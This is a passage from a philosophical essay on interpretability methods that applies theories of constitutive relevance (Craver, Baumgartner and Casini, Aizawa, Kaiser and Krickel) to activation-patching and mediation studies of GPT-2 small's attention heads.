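To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The treatment was to change "she" to "he", and the mediators were the heads' attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. Changing the attention in ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing it in all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in two neighboring middle layers. The heads' separate effects nearly summed to their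 joint effect, unlike those of the neurons.

The direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network isn't linear. However, the total effect was much smaller for these sentences than for the professions, averaging 0.249 on the 87 sentences in their main analysis. They had left out 73 others because the effect was negative or among the weakest, and the average across all 160 was only 0.115. The ten heads account for how GPT-2 small transmits this bias when it is fairly strong.

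### Mediation analysis since 2020

Mueller and colleagues credit this study with popularizing causal methods in interpretability. Researchers now commonly replace the activity of each model component in turn and rank the components by indirect effect. This requires a separate forward pass for every component, so for larger models they often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation.

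Later studies often find that a few heads transmit most of the effect. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a handful of heads mediated nearly all of the effect, and different visual tasks relied on different heads. *Matching Object or Relation?* reports a similar concentration in several recent models from three families. But in BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, Vig and colleagues found concentrated effects with one way of scoring the answers and not with another.

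A component's indirect effect also depends on the pair of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component e as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where x is the prompt the model is processing, x′ is the other prompt and Mₑ is the component's activity. Both prompts appear in the formula, so the score is a property of the component and the pair together. When Méloux and colleagues calculated these scores exactly for GPT-2 small's naming of the indirect object, they varied widely from one sentence to the next.

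Researchers usually average over many pairs and may then test whether the average could be due to chance. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a threshold by repeatedly flipping the signs of the measured effects at random, and keeps only the heads whose real effects exceed it. This is a reasonable guard against accidents in particular sentences, but it can't detect an irrelevant difference that every pair in the dataset shares.

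### What else differs between two prompts

The experimenter intervenes on tokens, but she usually wants to know about some property of the text, such as whether a name occurs twice. Replacing "John" with "Mark" removes the repetition but also changes the name, and most token changes have similar side effects. "Man" differs from "nurse" in gender, but it also doesn't name a profession, and it's a much more common word.

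The most obvious problem is that a change in wording can alter more than intended. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a test of how models find opposites. One prompt lists "Hot → Cold" and "Big → Small" and then asks for the opposite of "Clean". The other replaces "Hot" with "House" and "Big" with "Eagle", which keeps the format and the question but removes the pattern of opposites. This is a good control, but it also replaces adjectives with nouns, so a component sensitive to parts of speech could respond too.

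*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order, so word frequency and length can't explain its results. Suppose a prompt pairs names with drinks, as in "Ann tea, Bob milk, Ann". The right continuation is "tea". If we swap the pairs to get "Bob milk, Ann tea, Ann", the answer is still "tea", but Ann now belongs to the second pair. If we swap only the drinks, the answer becomes "milk". The paper reports that the effect was concentrated in two heads of the first layer for the first kind of swap, and spread over several layers for the second.

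Differences in *length and position* complicate comparisons between prompts. GPT-2 adds a different vector to each token depending on its position, so inserting a token near the beginning changes the input at every later position. Attention heads must also divide their attention among one more token at those positions. Before subtracting one run from the other, the experimenter has to decide which positions correspond. According to *reward-lens*, preferred and rejected answers typically differ in length. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) matched lengths by adding padding tokens, which aligns the positions but introduces tokens that were not in the original text.

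*Token frequency* is harder to control. Common names appear far more often in training data than rare ones, so a model may process them differently even when they play the same role in a sentence. If "John" always appears in the task prompts and a rarer name always replaces it in the baselines, each name should instead be used equally often on both sides, because averaging alone won't remove the difference. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) similarly averages its effects over both directions, so that each of the two rules under study serves as the source of the copied activity.

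A carefully matched pair can still give a result that holds only for one way of phrasing the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The book on the table" versus "The books on the table". They used 1,000 examples from several sentence templates and identified the most important connections between components for each template. The templates fell into two groups, and the important connections overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

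Measurement error might explain some of the differences. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the connections selected for one question may fail to reproduce the model's performance on that question, while those selected for a paraphrase succeed. It attributes this partly to noise in the gradient-based scores, and Wu and colleagues also used gradients. But random noise should reduce the overlap within groups as well as between them, so it doesn't easily explain Wu and colleagues' result. It seems more likely that GPT-2 small uses different connections for different templates. If so, averaging over templates could produce a list of components that the model never uses together.

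The choice of which word to change matters even within a single template. In the sentence about Mary and John, an experimenter can replace the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer to "John" but still leaves one name repeated. She can instead use the three-name baseline, which has no repetition. A component that detects only whether a name is repeated should respond to the second contrast but not to the first.

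Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of how to alter the prompt greatly affects which heads look important. GPT-2 small has heads called name movers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost all the methods they tried found the three main name movers, but when they changed only the second "John", the same kind of experiment missed most of them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the altered prompt essentially defines the task. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) assigned every prompt a fixed counterpart to keep results comparable, but this also made all the entries depend on the same choice of counterparts.

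### Swapping a word or adding noise

An experimenter can add random noise to a word's vector before the first layer instead of swapping the word. This removes information without requiring a suitable replacement. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, using noise with a spread three times that of the token vectors.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and either added noise to the landmark's name or swapped it for another, such as the Colosseum. They then restored the original activity of the MLP blocks in five neighboring layers at the last token of the name and measured how far the original answer recovered. Over 145 pairs of prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact there. With swaps, the peak hardly stood out. The researchers also varied the number of layers they restored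 together, and the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swaps.

The methods also identified different heads in GPT-2 small's naming task, where Zhang and Nanda disrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences. They suspected that noise had put the model into a state unlike any that ordinary text produces. Normally, the name movers' attention to the indirect object averaged 0.58. After a swap, their attention followed the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, it was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

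That division isn't strong evidence of a malfunction, because noise hides which name occurs twice, and a working mechanism might well produce the same division. Stronger evidence comes from a further test, in which Zhang and Nanda restored the normal activity of the heads that largely determine what the name movers do. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, this brought the score difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, so something other than the missing information was still interfering.

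Zhang and Nanda called their evidence tentative and didn't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps produced the sharper peaks. They recommend swapping in a similar word where possible, and using noise when there's no such word or the tokens don't line up.

More recent papers have adopted this advice without retesting it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) makes matched prompts by replacing one noun, verb or adjective. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) avoids both noise and zeros because they take a model outside its usual range, and instead compares several replacement values drawn from real inputs. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the noise along with other choices, and report highly unstable results across nearly all of them.

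A plain prompt contrast avoids the problem of noise because both runs start from real text, but choosing that text is difficult. A close swap keeps the model on familiar kinds of input, but it also hides every component that does the same thing on both prompts, as C does in the toy model. A more distant baseline can reveal some of those components, but it introduces more differences unrelated to the task.

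## What can the experiment show if the prompt only sets an input?

Even if a new prompt changes only the input to GPT-2 small's naming of the indirect object, recordings of the model's attention heads may be useful evidence. Craver himself now describes top-down experiments in much this way. Two of his critics, Baumgartner and Casini, have built a theory of constitution on the claim that nobody can intervene on a behavior with respect to its parts.

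### Three variables instead of two

Craver's original test relates two variables, a behavior and the activity of a part. Craver and colleagues adopt a suggestion from Harinen and Prychitko that the experiments involve three: the behavior's start conditions (ψin), the part's activity (φ), and the behavior's end conditions (ψout). The behavior itself, ψ, is the whole process that leads from ψin to ψout, and φ occurs during it. An experimenter can set ψin or alter φ and then look for later changes, so she never has to act on the process as a whole.

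For the worm, ψin is the touch and ψout is the backward movement. For GPT-2 small, ψin is the sentence in which "John" occurs twice, and ψout is the higher score for "Mary".

Prychitko illustrates the idea with three experiments on how monkeys see motion, which the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa retells in *Manipulationist New Mechanism*. In each, the monkeys watched a display in which some of the dots moved together (ψin), then looked toward one of two targets to report the direction (ψout). Newsome and Paré injected acid to damage a brain region called MT, after which the monkeys needed more of the dots to move together before they could tell the direction. Salzman and colleagues stimulated MT cells that respond most to one direction of motion, which biased what the monkeys saw. Britten and colleagues recorded from single MT neurons without altering them, and the neurons' responses typically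 matched how well the monkeys judged the motion. This last experiment is the top-down one, but we can describe it without saying that seeing motion caused the neurons to fire, because the dots caused them to fire.

Craver's 2007 book already contains a version of this idea. He writes that one intervenes on a behavior by providing the conditions for it, and says on the same page that the experiments aim to show that the part's activity is causally between the inputs and the outputs. In a footnote there, he warns against understanding the relation between component and whole causally. So the book treats providing an input as a way of intervening on the behavior. Craver and colleagues keep the procedure but no longer describe it as an intervention on the whole with respect to its parts.

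### Matched interlevel experiments

They replace mutual manipulability with a test they call matched interlevel experiments. To establish that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to ψ, the following results are jointly sufficient:

- **CR1i (inhibition).** When an experiment brings about ψin while an intervention prevents or inhibits X's φ-ing, the experimenter detects a change in ψout or its absence.
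- **CR1e (excitation).** When an intervention stimulates X's φ-ing, she detects ψout.
- **CR2\* (activation).** When an experiment brings about ψin and she detects ψout, she also detects X's φ-ing.

Another condition, matching, is that the first two experiments must alter activity of the same kind and range as the activity recorded in the third.

One head in GPT-2 small attends from the second "John" to the first. To test CR1i, the experimenter runs the original sentence and replaces the head's activity with an average. "Mary" should then lose some or all of its lead.

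CR1e is harder to apply. An experimenter can stimulate a touch neuron in a worm that nobody has touched, but a transformer does nothing without a prompt. So she needs a sentence that doesn't start the behavior, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mark gave a drink to". She runs the model on this sentence, replaces the head's activity with its activity on the original sentence, and checks whether "Mary" gains a lead over "John". A single head may move the scores only part of the way. Craver and colleagues mostly describe activities as on or off and refer to Pearl's work for the general case, so anyone applying CR1e to a transformer has to decide how large a shift is enough.

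CR2\* is the condition that a prompt contrast would meet. The experimenter runs the original sentence, confirms that "Mary" scores higher, and records the head attending to the first "John". Taken literally, the condition doesn't require a baseline prompt, but without one, a neuron that is equally active on every sentence would pass. Craver and colleagues evidently want to exclude such a neuron, since they say that the experiment tests whether ψin causes the part's activity.

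In the toy model with output Y = 2AC + P, only A passes all three tests. It is 0 on the baseline and 1 on the task prompt. Setting it to 0 on the task prompt lowers the output from 3 to 1, and setting it to 1 on the baseline raises the output from 0 to 2. B passes CR2\*, but changing it never affects the output. C passes CR1i, but it is 1 on both prompts, so the task prompt doesn't activate it and setting it to 1 on the baseline changes nothing.

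Craver and colleagues think the common description of top-down experiments as merely correlational is only half true, because the experimenter brings about ψin and so finds out whether it drives φ. Their case is particularly good for transformers, because choosing a prompt is an ideal intervention on the tokens. If a head behaves differently on two prompts, the difference between the prompts caused it to. This establishes the causal link from the prompt to the head, but bottom-up experiments have to establish the link from the head to the answer.

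### Betweenness

These results are only evidence of constitutive relevance. According to Craver and colleagues, a part is constitutively relevant because its activity lies on the causal process leading from ψin to ψout. They call this causal betweenness and describe it as a kind of causal mediation. If they're right, the indirect effects that Vig and colleagues measured are evidence of constitutive relevance, since a head that transmits part of the prompt's effect to the scores lies between the prompt and the scores.

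This account also removes a difficulty that Krickel's account has with the start of a behavior. For Craver and colleagues, ψin and ψout mark where a process starts and ends but lie outside it. Choosing the prompt as ψin therefore means deciding that it isn't part of the naming, and the test doesn't require it to be.

In 1956, before the debate about mechanisms, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined betweenness using probabilities. Roughly, an event Y is between X and Z if Z is more probable given Y than given X, and if X makes no further difference to the probability of Z once we know Y has happened. Wesley Salmon objected that an intermediate event can make the outcome less likely, as when a soccer ball goes into the goal off the referee's head. The definition also fails for a deterministic network. In the toy model, an output of 3 is certain given the task prompt and equally certain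 given that component A is active, so component A doesn't raise the probability of that output, although it transmits part of the effect. Craver and colleagues conclude that betweenness requires a continuous process in which each event helps produce the next, but they leave open what it means for one event to produce another.

### Is it only causation?

Baumgartner and Casini object that this is no longer a theory of constitution. In Craver's 2007 test, the behavior and its part depended on each other. Now φ depends on ψin and ψout depends on φ, each in one direction only, and the behavior itself isn't one of the variables. They add that changing ψin leaves the mapping from inputs to outputs as it was. The remaining task is to find the causal structure between two variables, and there are already well-developed methods for that. Constitutive explanation thus becomes a kind of causal explanation,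 whereas Craver's book presented it as distinct. Baumgartner and Casini note that Weinberger made a similar criticism of Harinen's account in 2019, and that Craver and colleagues don't address it even though it applies equally to their own.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, objects that the account eliminates levels. If being a constituent is just being on a causal path, he argues, there are only chains of activities at some fundamental level and no mechanisms with several levels. Kistler agrees that the experiments directly reveal only causal relations, but he thinks those relations can involve variables at different levels. He thinks researchers should first build a causal model for each supposed part, then combine the models using what they know about where and when things happen.

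Craver and colleagues had welcomed the connection with causal mediation, calling it "a desired outcome, not a result to be shunned". They also deny that levels disappear. The head's activity has causal relations with the prompt before it and the scores after it, but it is part of the naming. They think those causal relations make it a relevant part without making it a cause or an effect of the naming.

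Baumgartner and Casini are right that every experiment on the list tests a causal claim, and the part-whole relation comes from how Craver and colleagues describe ψ rather than from any result. This seems to matter little for the study of transformers. Someone who wants to know which heads carry information about the repeated name to the answer is asking a causal question, and she can use the list to investigate it. She only has to give up the claim that she has also found a non-causal kind of dependence.

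### Ruling parts out

The other complaint is that the test can never show that something is *not* a constituent, because a part that fails one of the conditions might still be one. In his book, Craver wanted to distinguish good explanations from bad ones by whether they describe all and only the relevant parts, and Baumgartner and Casini think the new account no longer allows this. They especially criticize using the test in debates about whether the mind extends beyond the body, because a test that can only show that something is a constituent is biased toward the conclusion that the mind does extend. One philosopher, for example, has used the test to argue that a wearable holographic device is a constituent of its user's thinking about protein structure.

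Craver and colleagues present their conditions only as sufficient. Their examples of why include a person's second kidney, which compensates if the first is missing, and the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedaling doesn't move the bicycle without the bracket, but you can't propel the bicycle by acting on the bracket, and pedaling doesn't change it. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a constituent. They add that the order of events or the anatomy can also provide evidence about constituents. For example, two neurons that don't connect can't influence each other directly.

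This sort of evidence is unusually good for transformers because their causal graph is known in advance. The objection also applies more to the list of experiments than to betweenness itself. In the toy model, B has no influence on the output, so it isn't between the prompt and the output, whatever we can conclude from the list. Baumgartner and Casini themselves say that a standard test of whether influence travels through a variable is both sufficient and necessary under ideal conditions. The test is to change the input while blocking the other routes. An experimenter can come close to those conditions in a transformer because she can hold any activation fixed while changing others, though in practice the number of combinations she would have to try limits how close she can get.

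The bracket is a more serious problem. Baumgartner and Casini distinguish several things that "causally between" might mean. If it means lying on a causal path, either of the bottom-up experiments would be enough together with CR2\*, so it's puzzling that Craver and colleagues demand both. If it means that influence actually travels along the path, Baumgartner and Casini have a case that meets every condition even though the part's two causal links never operate in the same circumstances. The bracket isn't between the pedaling and the movement on either reading, because pedaling doesn't affect it. To include it, Craver and colleagues would have to count conditions that merely make the process possible, but then gravity and the friction of the road would also be constituents of cycling. Requiring constituents to be parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but Craver and colleagues had dropped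 the parthood requirement and considered that an improvement.

In a transformer, C corresponds to the bracket and the electricity supply corresponds to gravity. The output depends on both, and neither responds to the prompt. If we restored the parthood requirement, every component whose steady activity the answer needs would become a constituent of the naming. The requirement would be easy to apply, since nobody disputes which heads and neurons belong to GPT-2 small. But Craver originally used top-down experiments to exclude the beating heart from the mechanism for completing words, and a prompt contrast that let in everything like C could no longer make that kind of exclusion. It seems better to say that C is necessary for the naming but is not between the prompt and the answer.

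### No De-Coupling

In *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), Baumgartner and Casini build a theory from the failure of Craver's original test. The test fails because whatever changes a behavior also changes at least one of its constituents, by a separate route. They think this same fact distinguishes constitution from other relations. On their theory, the prompt is a common cause of the naming and of activity in the heads. The heads make up the naming only if every possible cause that changes the naming also changes at least one of them.

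They call the theory No De-Coupling. A part's activity φ₁ is constitutively relevant to a behavior ψ if and only if there is some set of variables, V, that includes ψ and a group of activities Φ = {φ₁, …, φₙ}, such that:

1. **Parthood.** Every occurrence of the activities in Φ is part of an occurrence of ψ in space and time.
2. **Coupling.** Whatever in V causes ψ also causes, by a separate route, one or more members of Φ.
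3. **Minimality.** If we remove any member from Φ, the remaining ones no longer satisfy Coupling.
4. **No De-Coupling.** Coupling continues to hold however many further variables we add to V.

The fat-handedness criterion of Baumgartner and Gebharter already contained something like the second condition. Its minimality requirement removes parts that change along with a phenomenon but don't contribute to it. For example, stopping a car's engine stops both the air conditioning and the car. The air conditioning is redundant because, with the engine still on the list of parts, something on the list still changes whenever the car's movement does. A crash may warp the ashtray as well as stop the car, and the ashtray is redundant for the same reason. This also answers Krickel's example of the broken windshield, provided that the hammer damages some part that makes the car go.

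Like Baumgartner and Gebharter, Baumgartner and Casini treat a long and varied search that fails to find a separating cause as evidence of constitution. They conclude that no experiment could decisively establish constitution, even under ideal conditions. Their argument is abductive, meaning that the failed search supports constitution because constitution would best explain the failure.

Because the theory's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, they also determine what isn't a constituent. Both kidneys are constituents because each belongs to some minimal group, even if they don't belong to the same one. The bottom bracket isn't a constituent because Baumgartner and Casini assume that it varies independently of the bicycle's movement. But evidence of this kind can never conclusively show that something is or isn't a constituent. Finding a cause that separates a group from the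 behavior rules out that group, but any of its members might still belong to another group that nobody has tried.

Woodward objects to the term "common cause" because, as Baumgartner and Casini report his view, it must be possible to fix each effect of a common cause independently of the other, and this isn't possible for a behavior and the parts on which it supervenes. They reply that their argument needs only the two paths, and that anyone who dislikes the term can call the prompt a "two-path cause". In a transformer, "common cause" suits the case where the two effects are a head and the final scores, because an experimenter can fix either while changing the other. It doesn't suit a head and the whole computation that includes it, because changing one step of a computation changes the whole.

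Baumgartner and Casini left open whether scientists reason this way. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm argue that neuroscientists do. Their example is research on long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in how well a synapse transmits signals after rapid stimulation, which many researchers think helps store memories. On their interpretation, experiments that alter either the synapses or the learning repeatedly fail to separate the two, which is indirect evidence that one is a constituent of the other. They also note that few experiments manipulate learning to study the synapses. Interpretability researchers can make the equivalent manipulation easily, by typing a different prompt.

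### Separating a head from the answer

A change of prompt can be a separating cause in a transformer. Suppose someone proposes that A is the only constituent of the toy model's behavior. An experimenter can change the prompt from 0 to 1 while holding A at 0. The output still rises from 0 to 1, so A alone doesn't satisfy the theory. Mediation analysis calls this rise the direct effect. A group of heads is therefore incomplete if the prompt has a direct effect on the answer that bypasses the group.

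Prompts alone would never reveal this, because A changes whenever the output does. The experimenter has to intervene on the model's internals to separate the two.

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified would probably also fail a strict application of Coupling, because they account for only most of the task. The experimenter could add more heads and neurons until nothing bypasses them. But adding everything is guaranteed to work, since the entire computation meets Coupling as trivially as it met the fat-handedness criterion.

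The abductive argument has a deeper problem here, because a transformer's causal graph already explains why a prompt can't get around the model's components. Every path from the prompt to the scores goes through them, so we don't need to posit a further relation. Baumgartner and Casini say that a purely causal model gives no reason why nobody can find a separating cause, which may be fair for a brain, where researchers don't know all the routes.

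Whether Minimality can select the important heads from the full set depends on what counts as a change in the naming. Suppose first that the naming changes only when the scores do. An experimenter can alter the running vector after the last layer without changing any head. So any group that must change whenever the naming does has to include that vector or the scores computed from it. But a group containing only the vector or only the scores already changes whenever the scores do, which makes all the heads redundant. The theory would then imply that no head is a constituent of the naming.

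Now suppose the naming is the whole computation and changes whenever any activation does. Then altering any one head while holding the others fixed changes the naming, so no head is redundant, and even a head that never affects the scores is a constituent of the naming.

Baumgartner and Casini presumably want something in between. They count a car's engine, axle and wheels as constituents of its cruising, but not its ashtray, even though the engine affects the car's speed only through the wheels. To get a similar result for GPT-2 small, we would have to say which changes inside the model are changes in the naming. That's very close to saying which heads take part in it, which is what we wanted to learn from the theory. Kistler makes a related complaint about a later account that Baumgartner and Casini developed with Krickel. He argues that it isn't adequate for mechanisms that contain causal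 chains or parallel activities, and a transformer contains many of both.

### Explaining one result at a time

Aizawa also thinks that scientists infer constitution as an explanation, but he thinks a single experiment can support the inference, without a long series of failed attempts at separation. Suppose someone touches a worm's head, the touch neuron fires, and the worm turns. One explanation is that the firing implements the turning, where "implements" is Aizawa's term for the relation between a part's activity and the behavior it helps make up. The result supports this explanation insofar as it is a good one. The support is defeasible, because a rival explanation may turn out to be better.

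The same reasoning applies to the head that attends to the first "John". If it helps implement the naming, that would explain why it becomes active when "Mary" gets the higher score. But the recordings fit equally well with a rival explanation, that the repeated name activates this head and affects the scores through other heads. If ablating the head lowers the score of "Mary", that would be evidence against the rival. If ablating it never makes any difference, that would be evidence against the first hypothesis. Aizawa agrees that excluding rivals is central to this kind of inference, though he gives no rule for how much support a result provides before anyone has excluded them.

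Aizawa mainly criticizes Craver and colleagues for omitting experiments that stay at one level. In research on flutter, the feeling that a rapid vibration produces on the skin, Talbot and colleagues recorded from monkey neurons that fired in time with the vibration. They also vibrated the skin of human subjects and asked what they felt, without recording from their brains. Romo and colleagues later stimulated the monkeys' cortex directly, and the monkeys pressed a button to show which of two stimuli had the higher frequency. Kaplan had used the two monkey experiments to illustrate mutual manipulability. Aizawa points out that Talbot and colleagues saw the combination of methods as the strength of their work, whereas the matched experiments do not include the human reports. The research on motion is similar, because the monkeys first had to learn to signal which way the dots were moving, and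 the experimenters had to check that they could.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind when they measured how often GPT-2 small ranks the indirect object above the repeated name. They compared prompts with answers without examining what happens in between. On Aizawa's view, such results can support claims about a model's internal workings. If the model ranks the repeated name lower whatever the order of the names and the wording of the sentence, some part of it presumably detects repetition. Craver and colleagues needn't disagree, because they allow for other kinds of evidence. Aizawa claims only that their test fails to describe much of what scientists do, not that it is mistaken.

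A single prompt contrast therefore counts for different amounts on the three accounts. Suppose the head attends to the first "John" when the name is repeated and not on the baseline. For Craver and colleagues, this establishes that the prompt affects the head but leaves open whether the head affects the answer. Baumgartner and Casini would see one failure to separate the head from the naming, but would give it little weight because the experimenter didn't try to change the answer without changing the head. Only Aizawa would already count the recording as some reason to think the head helps implement the naming. He would have to say the same about B in the toy model, until someone altered B and found that the output stayed the same.

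## Is the behavior a single performance or an input-output mapping?

Whether a new prompt manipulates GPT-2 small's naming of "Mary" depends partly on what "the naming" refers to. There are at least three candidates:

- the output on one prompt, meaning the final scores, in which "Mary" is ahead of "John";
- the performance, meaning everything the model does on one occasion between receiving the sentence and producing the scores;
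- the mapping, meaning the function that assigns an output to every relevant prompt, including prompts that nobody has ever run.

A new prompt produces a new performance, usually with a different output, but it doesn't change the input-output mapping. So two people who disagree about whether prompts manipulate behavior may just mean different things by "behavior."

### What kind of thing is a phenomenon?

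Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, point out that philosophers had written a lot about mechanisms but hardly anything about what a phenomenon is. Craver's 2007 book calls a phenomenon a complex input-output relationship in one place and an acting entity in another, and Kaiser and Krickel doubt that it can be both. They test several proposals against three requirements. A proposal must fit what life scientists actually explain, and it must keep explaining something by its parts distinct from explaining it by its earlier causes. It must also make the phenomenon something a mechanism could constitute, so the phenomenon must take up space and time.

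One proposal is that the phenomenon is the state in which a mechanism ends. When a cell divides, the end state is two cells. But this state comes after the division, so the mechanism causes it and doesn't constitute it. The same goes for GPT-2 small's final scores, which the model computes after the heads have finished. The heads help explain why "Mary" got the higher score on this occasion, but as causes of the score rather than parts of it.

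The mapping is more like a disposition, which an object can have without ever exercising it. Kaiser and Krickel admit that dispositions look like good candidates for what mechanisms explain, since botanists study the disposition of plants to grow toward light. But they object that, for philosophers such as Craver, mechanisms consist of things that are actually happening. A glass is fragile because the bonds between its molecules break easily, which is a further disposition. Describing the bonds actually breaking would explain why the glass broke, not why it was fragile. Kaiser and Krickel grant that a philosopher who takes mechanisms to consist of dispositions could explain the fragility too.

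A similar distinction applies to transformers. We'd explain the mapping by describing the weights, which determine what each head would attend to in any given text, and we'd explain a performance by describing what the heads did attend to. A prompt contrast records the heads' activity, so it is primarily evidence about performances.

Kaiser and Krickel conclude that a phenomenon is an object engaged in a process, event or state, such as a muscle fiber contracting or a rat finding its way through a water maze. A phenomenon is primarily a particular occurrence, and general truths, such as that neurons fire when a certain stimulus is present, depend on the particular cases. Kaiser and Krickel had the life sciences in mind, but GPT-2 small completing a sentence seems to fit their description. The heads are parts of the network and are active during the forward pass.

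The same weights produce the same activations on the same prompt, apart from rounding errors, so we can learn about all performances on that prompt by observing one. But the mapping also includes other prompts, and we can't learn how the model handles those from that one performance.

### The argument from the unchanged mapping

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, describe a behavior as a process that leads from ψin to ψout, but they also refer to a level of input-output relations. Baumgartner and Casini take the phenomenon to be such a relation, the way values of ψout depend on values of ψin. They argue that top-down experiments do not change this relation. A tap on the worm's head changes ψin and therefore ψout, but not how the worm responds to any given touch. Changing that would require altering the causal structure behind the response,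 which is why they mention rewiring the worm's brain.

A transformer's weights are the counterpart of the worm's wiring. Let F_w(x) be the scores that a model with weights w gives on prompt x. If we change the prompt to x′, we get F_w(x′), the same function evaluated at a different input. Only a change in the weights, from w to w′, can give a different function, F_w′.

The toy model with output Y = 2AC + P shows the same thing. Since A = P and C = 1, the output is always 3P. Changing P from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 3, but the rule is still 3P. If we hold A at 0 on every prompt, the rule becomes P. Holding B at 0 doesn't change the rule.

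So if the behavior is the mapping, ablating a head on every prompt can change the behavior, but a prompt contrast can't. However carefully an experimenter chooses her prompts, each of them is only an input to the function. (Instructions or examples in a prompt might seem to give the model a new mapping for the question that follows them, which is a separate problem.)

Rewiring the model to change its input-output mapping is not a proper top-down experiment. Suppose an experimenter retrains GPT-2 small until it prefers the repeated name, and then records the heads on the original sentence. Their activity may well have changed, but the training altered the heads' weights directly, so the change in activity didn't come about through the mapping. If she instead adds a step after the last layer that swaps the scores of "Mary" and "John", the model answers "John". Its mapping is now different,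 but the activity of every head is exactly the same as before.

Neither experiment acts on a head by changing the mapping, and it's hard to see how any experiment could. Baumgartner and Casini would presumably agree, because they think ideal interventions on a phenomenon with respect to its constituents are impossible. So if the behavior is the mapping, interpretability researchers still wouldn't satisfy CR2 by changing the weights instead of the prompt.

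### Starting a performance

A defender of prompt contrasts can reply that they aren't meant to manipulate the mapping. Stroking a worm's head causes a reversal that wouldn't otherwise have happened, even though it doesn't rewire the worm. If the reversal is what we want to explain, the experimenter has determined whether it occurs. In the same way, the sentence with the repeated name causes GPT-2 small to name the indirect object on this occasion, when it would otherwise have done something else. The experiment even depends on the mapping staying the same, because otherwise the two runs would come from two different models.

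This reply fits Craver and colleagues' account better than the mapping does. They write that the causal transition between ψin and ψout "just is ψ", and a transition happens at a particular time. They also say that they developed their account for particular events and that it still has to be extended to types of events.

Baumgartner and Casini object that this can't be what Craver and colleagues mean, because Woodward's methods apply to variables, not to one-time events. Krickel disagrees, using Woodward's separate account of causation between actual events, which represents a particular event as a variable having a certain value. The disagreement makes little difference here. Let N be 1 if the model names the indirect object in a given run and 0 if it doesn't. Each run gives N a value, which the experimenter can change by choosing another prompt.

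Baumgartner and Gebharter themselves treated behaviors as single performances. They counted touching a Mimosa as a cause of its leaves folding, although a touch doesn't change how the plant responds to touches in general.

The reply shows only that a prompt can manipulate the behavior in the sense of causing a performance. It does not show that the prompt ideally intervenes on that performance with respect to its parts, so the objection about fat-handedness stands. A top-down intervention that satisfies Woodward's conditions would still have to be, as Krickel proposes, an intervention on an early stage of the performance.

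### Three changes to one sentence

Consider three ways to change the sentence about Mary and John.

An experimenter could swap the names to get "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". She could replace the second "John" with "Mark", which removes the task. Or she could make the sentence harder, perhaps by inserting a long clause about the store before the second "John". The table lists the results we'd expect, judging by how GPT-2 small handles ordinary sentences like this.

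| Change to the sentence | Output | Performance of the naming | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names exchanged | "John" is ahead instead of "Mary" | Occurs in both runs, with different names | Unchanged |
| Repeated name replaced | "Mary" loses her clear lead | Occurs only on the original sentence | Unchanged |
| Sentence made harder | "Mary" is probably still ahead, but by less | Occurs in both runs, but may go differently | Unchanged |

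Exchanging the names reverses the answer. But a head that attends from the repeated name to its earlier copy should have almost the same attention pattern in both runs, since the copy is in the same place. If the behavior were the output, we would have changed it completely without changing where this head attends, and we might conclude that the head's attention is unrelated to the behavior. If the behavior is the performance, the unchanged attention is expected, because the model names the indirect object in both runs and a head that helps it do this should be active in both.

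Of these changes, only replacing the repeated name makes the performance disappear, so it is the closest to the contrast between touching a worm and leaving it alone.

The harder sentence is an intermediate case. Kaiser and Krickel, following Craver, say that to characterize a phenomenon fully we need to know its typical input and output, and also what brings it about, what prevents it, and what modulates it, meaning what changes some of its features without preventing it. The harder sentence is longer, which would make it a modulating condition for the naming. Comparing it with the original could reveal heads that work differently when the names are farther apart. The comparison would miss a head that does the same essential work on both sentences, and it would pick up heads that respond only to the extra clause. Jamaa and colleagues' comparison of hard and easy sums has the same limitation,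 because a unit equally necessary for both kinds of sum won't stand out.

### When is the behavior absent?

Craver and colleagues say that experiments that inhibit the behavior from the top down are the control conditions for experiments that trigger it. For the worm, the simplest control is not to touch it. An untouched worm is still active and may be crawling forward, with many of its neurons firing, but anyone watching can see that it isn't backing up.

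GPT-2 small computes nothing without a prompt. When given one, it runs all 144 heads and scores every token in its vocabulary, whatever the prompt is about. So we can't establish that the naming is absent by recording the model at rest. We need a description of the task to decide what would count as the naming being absent.

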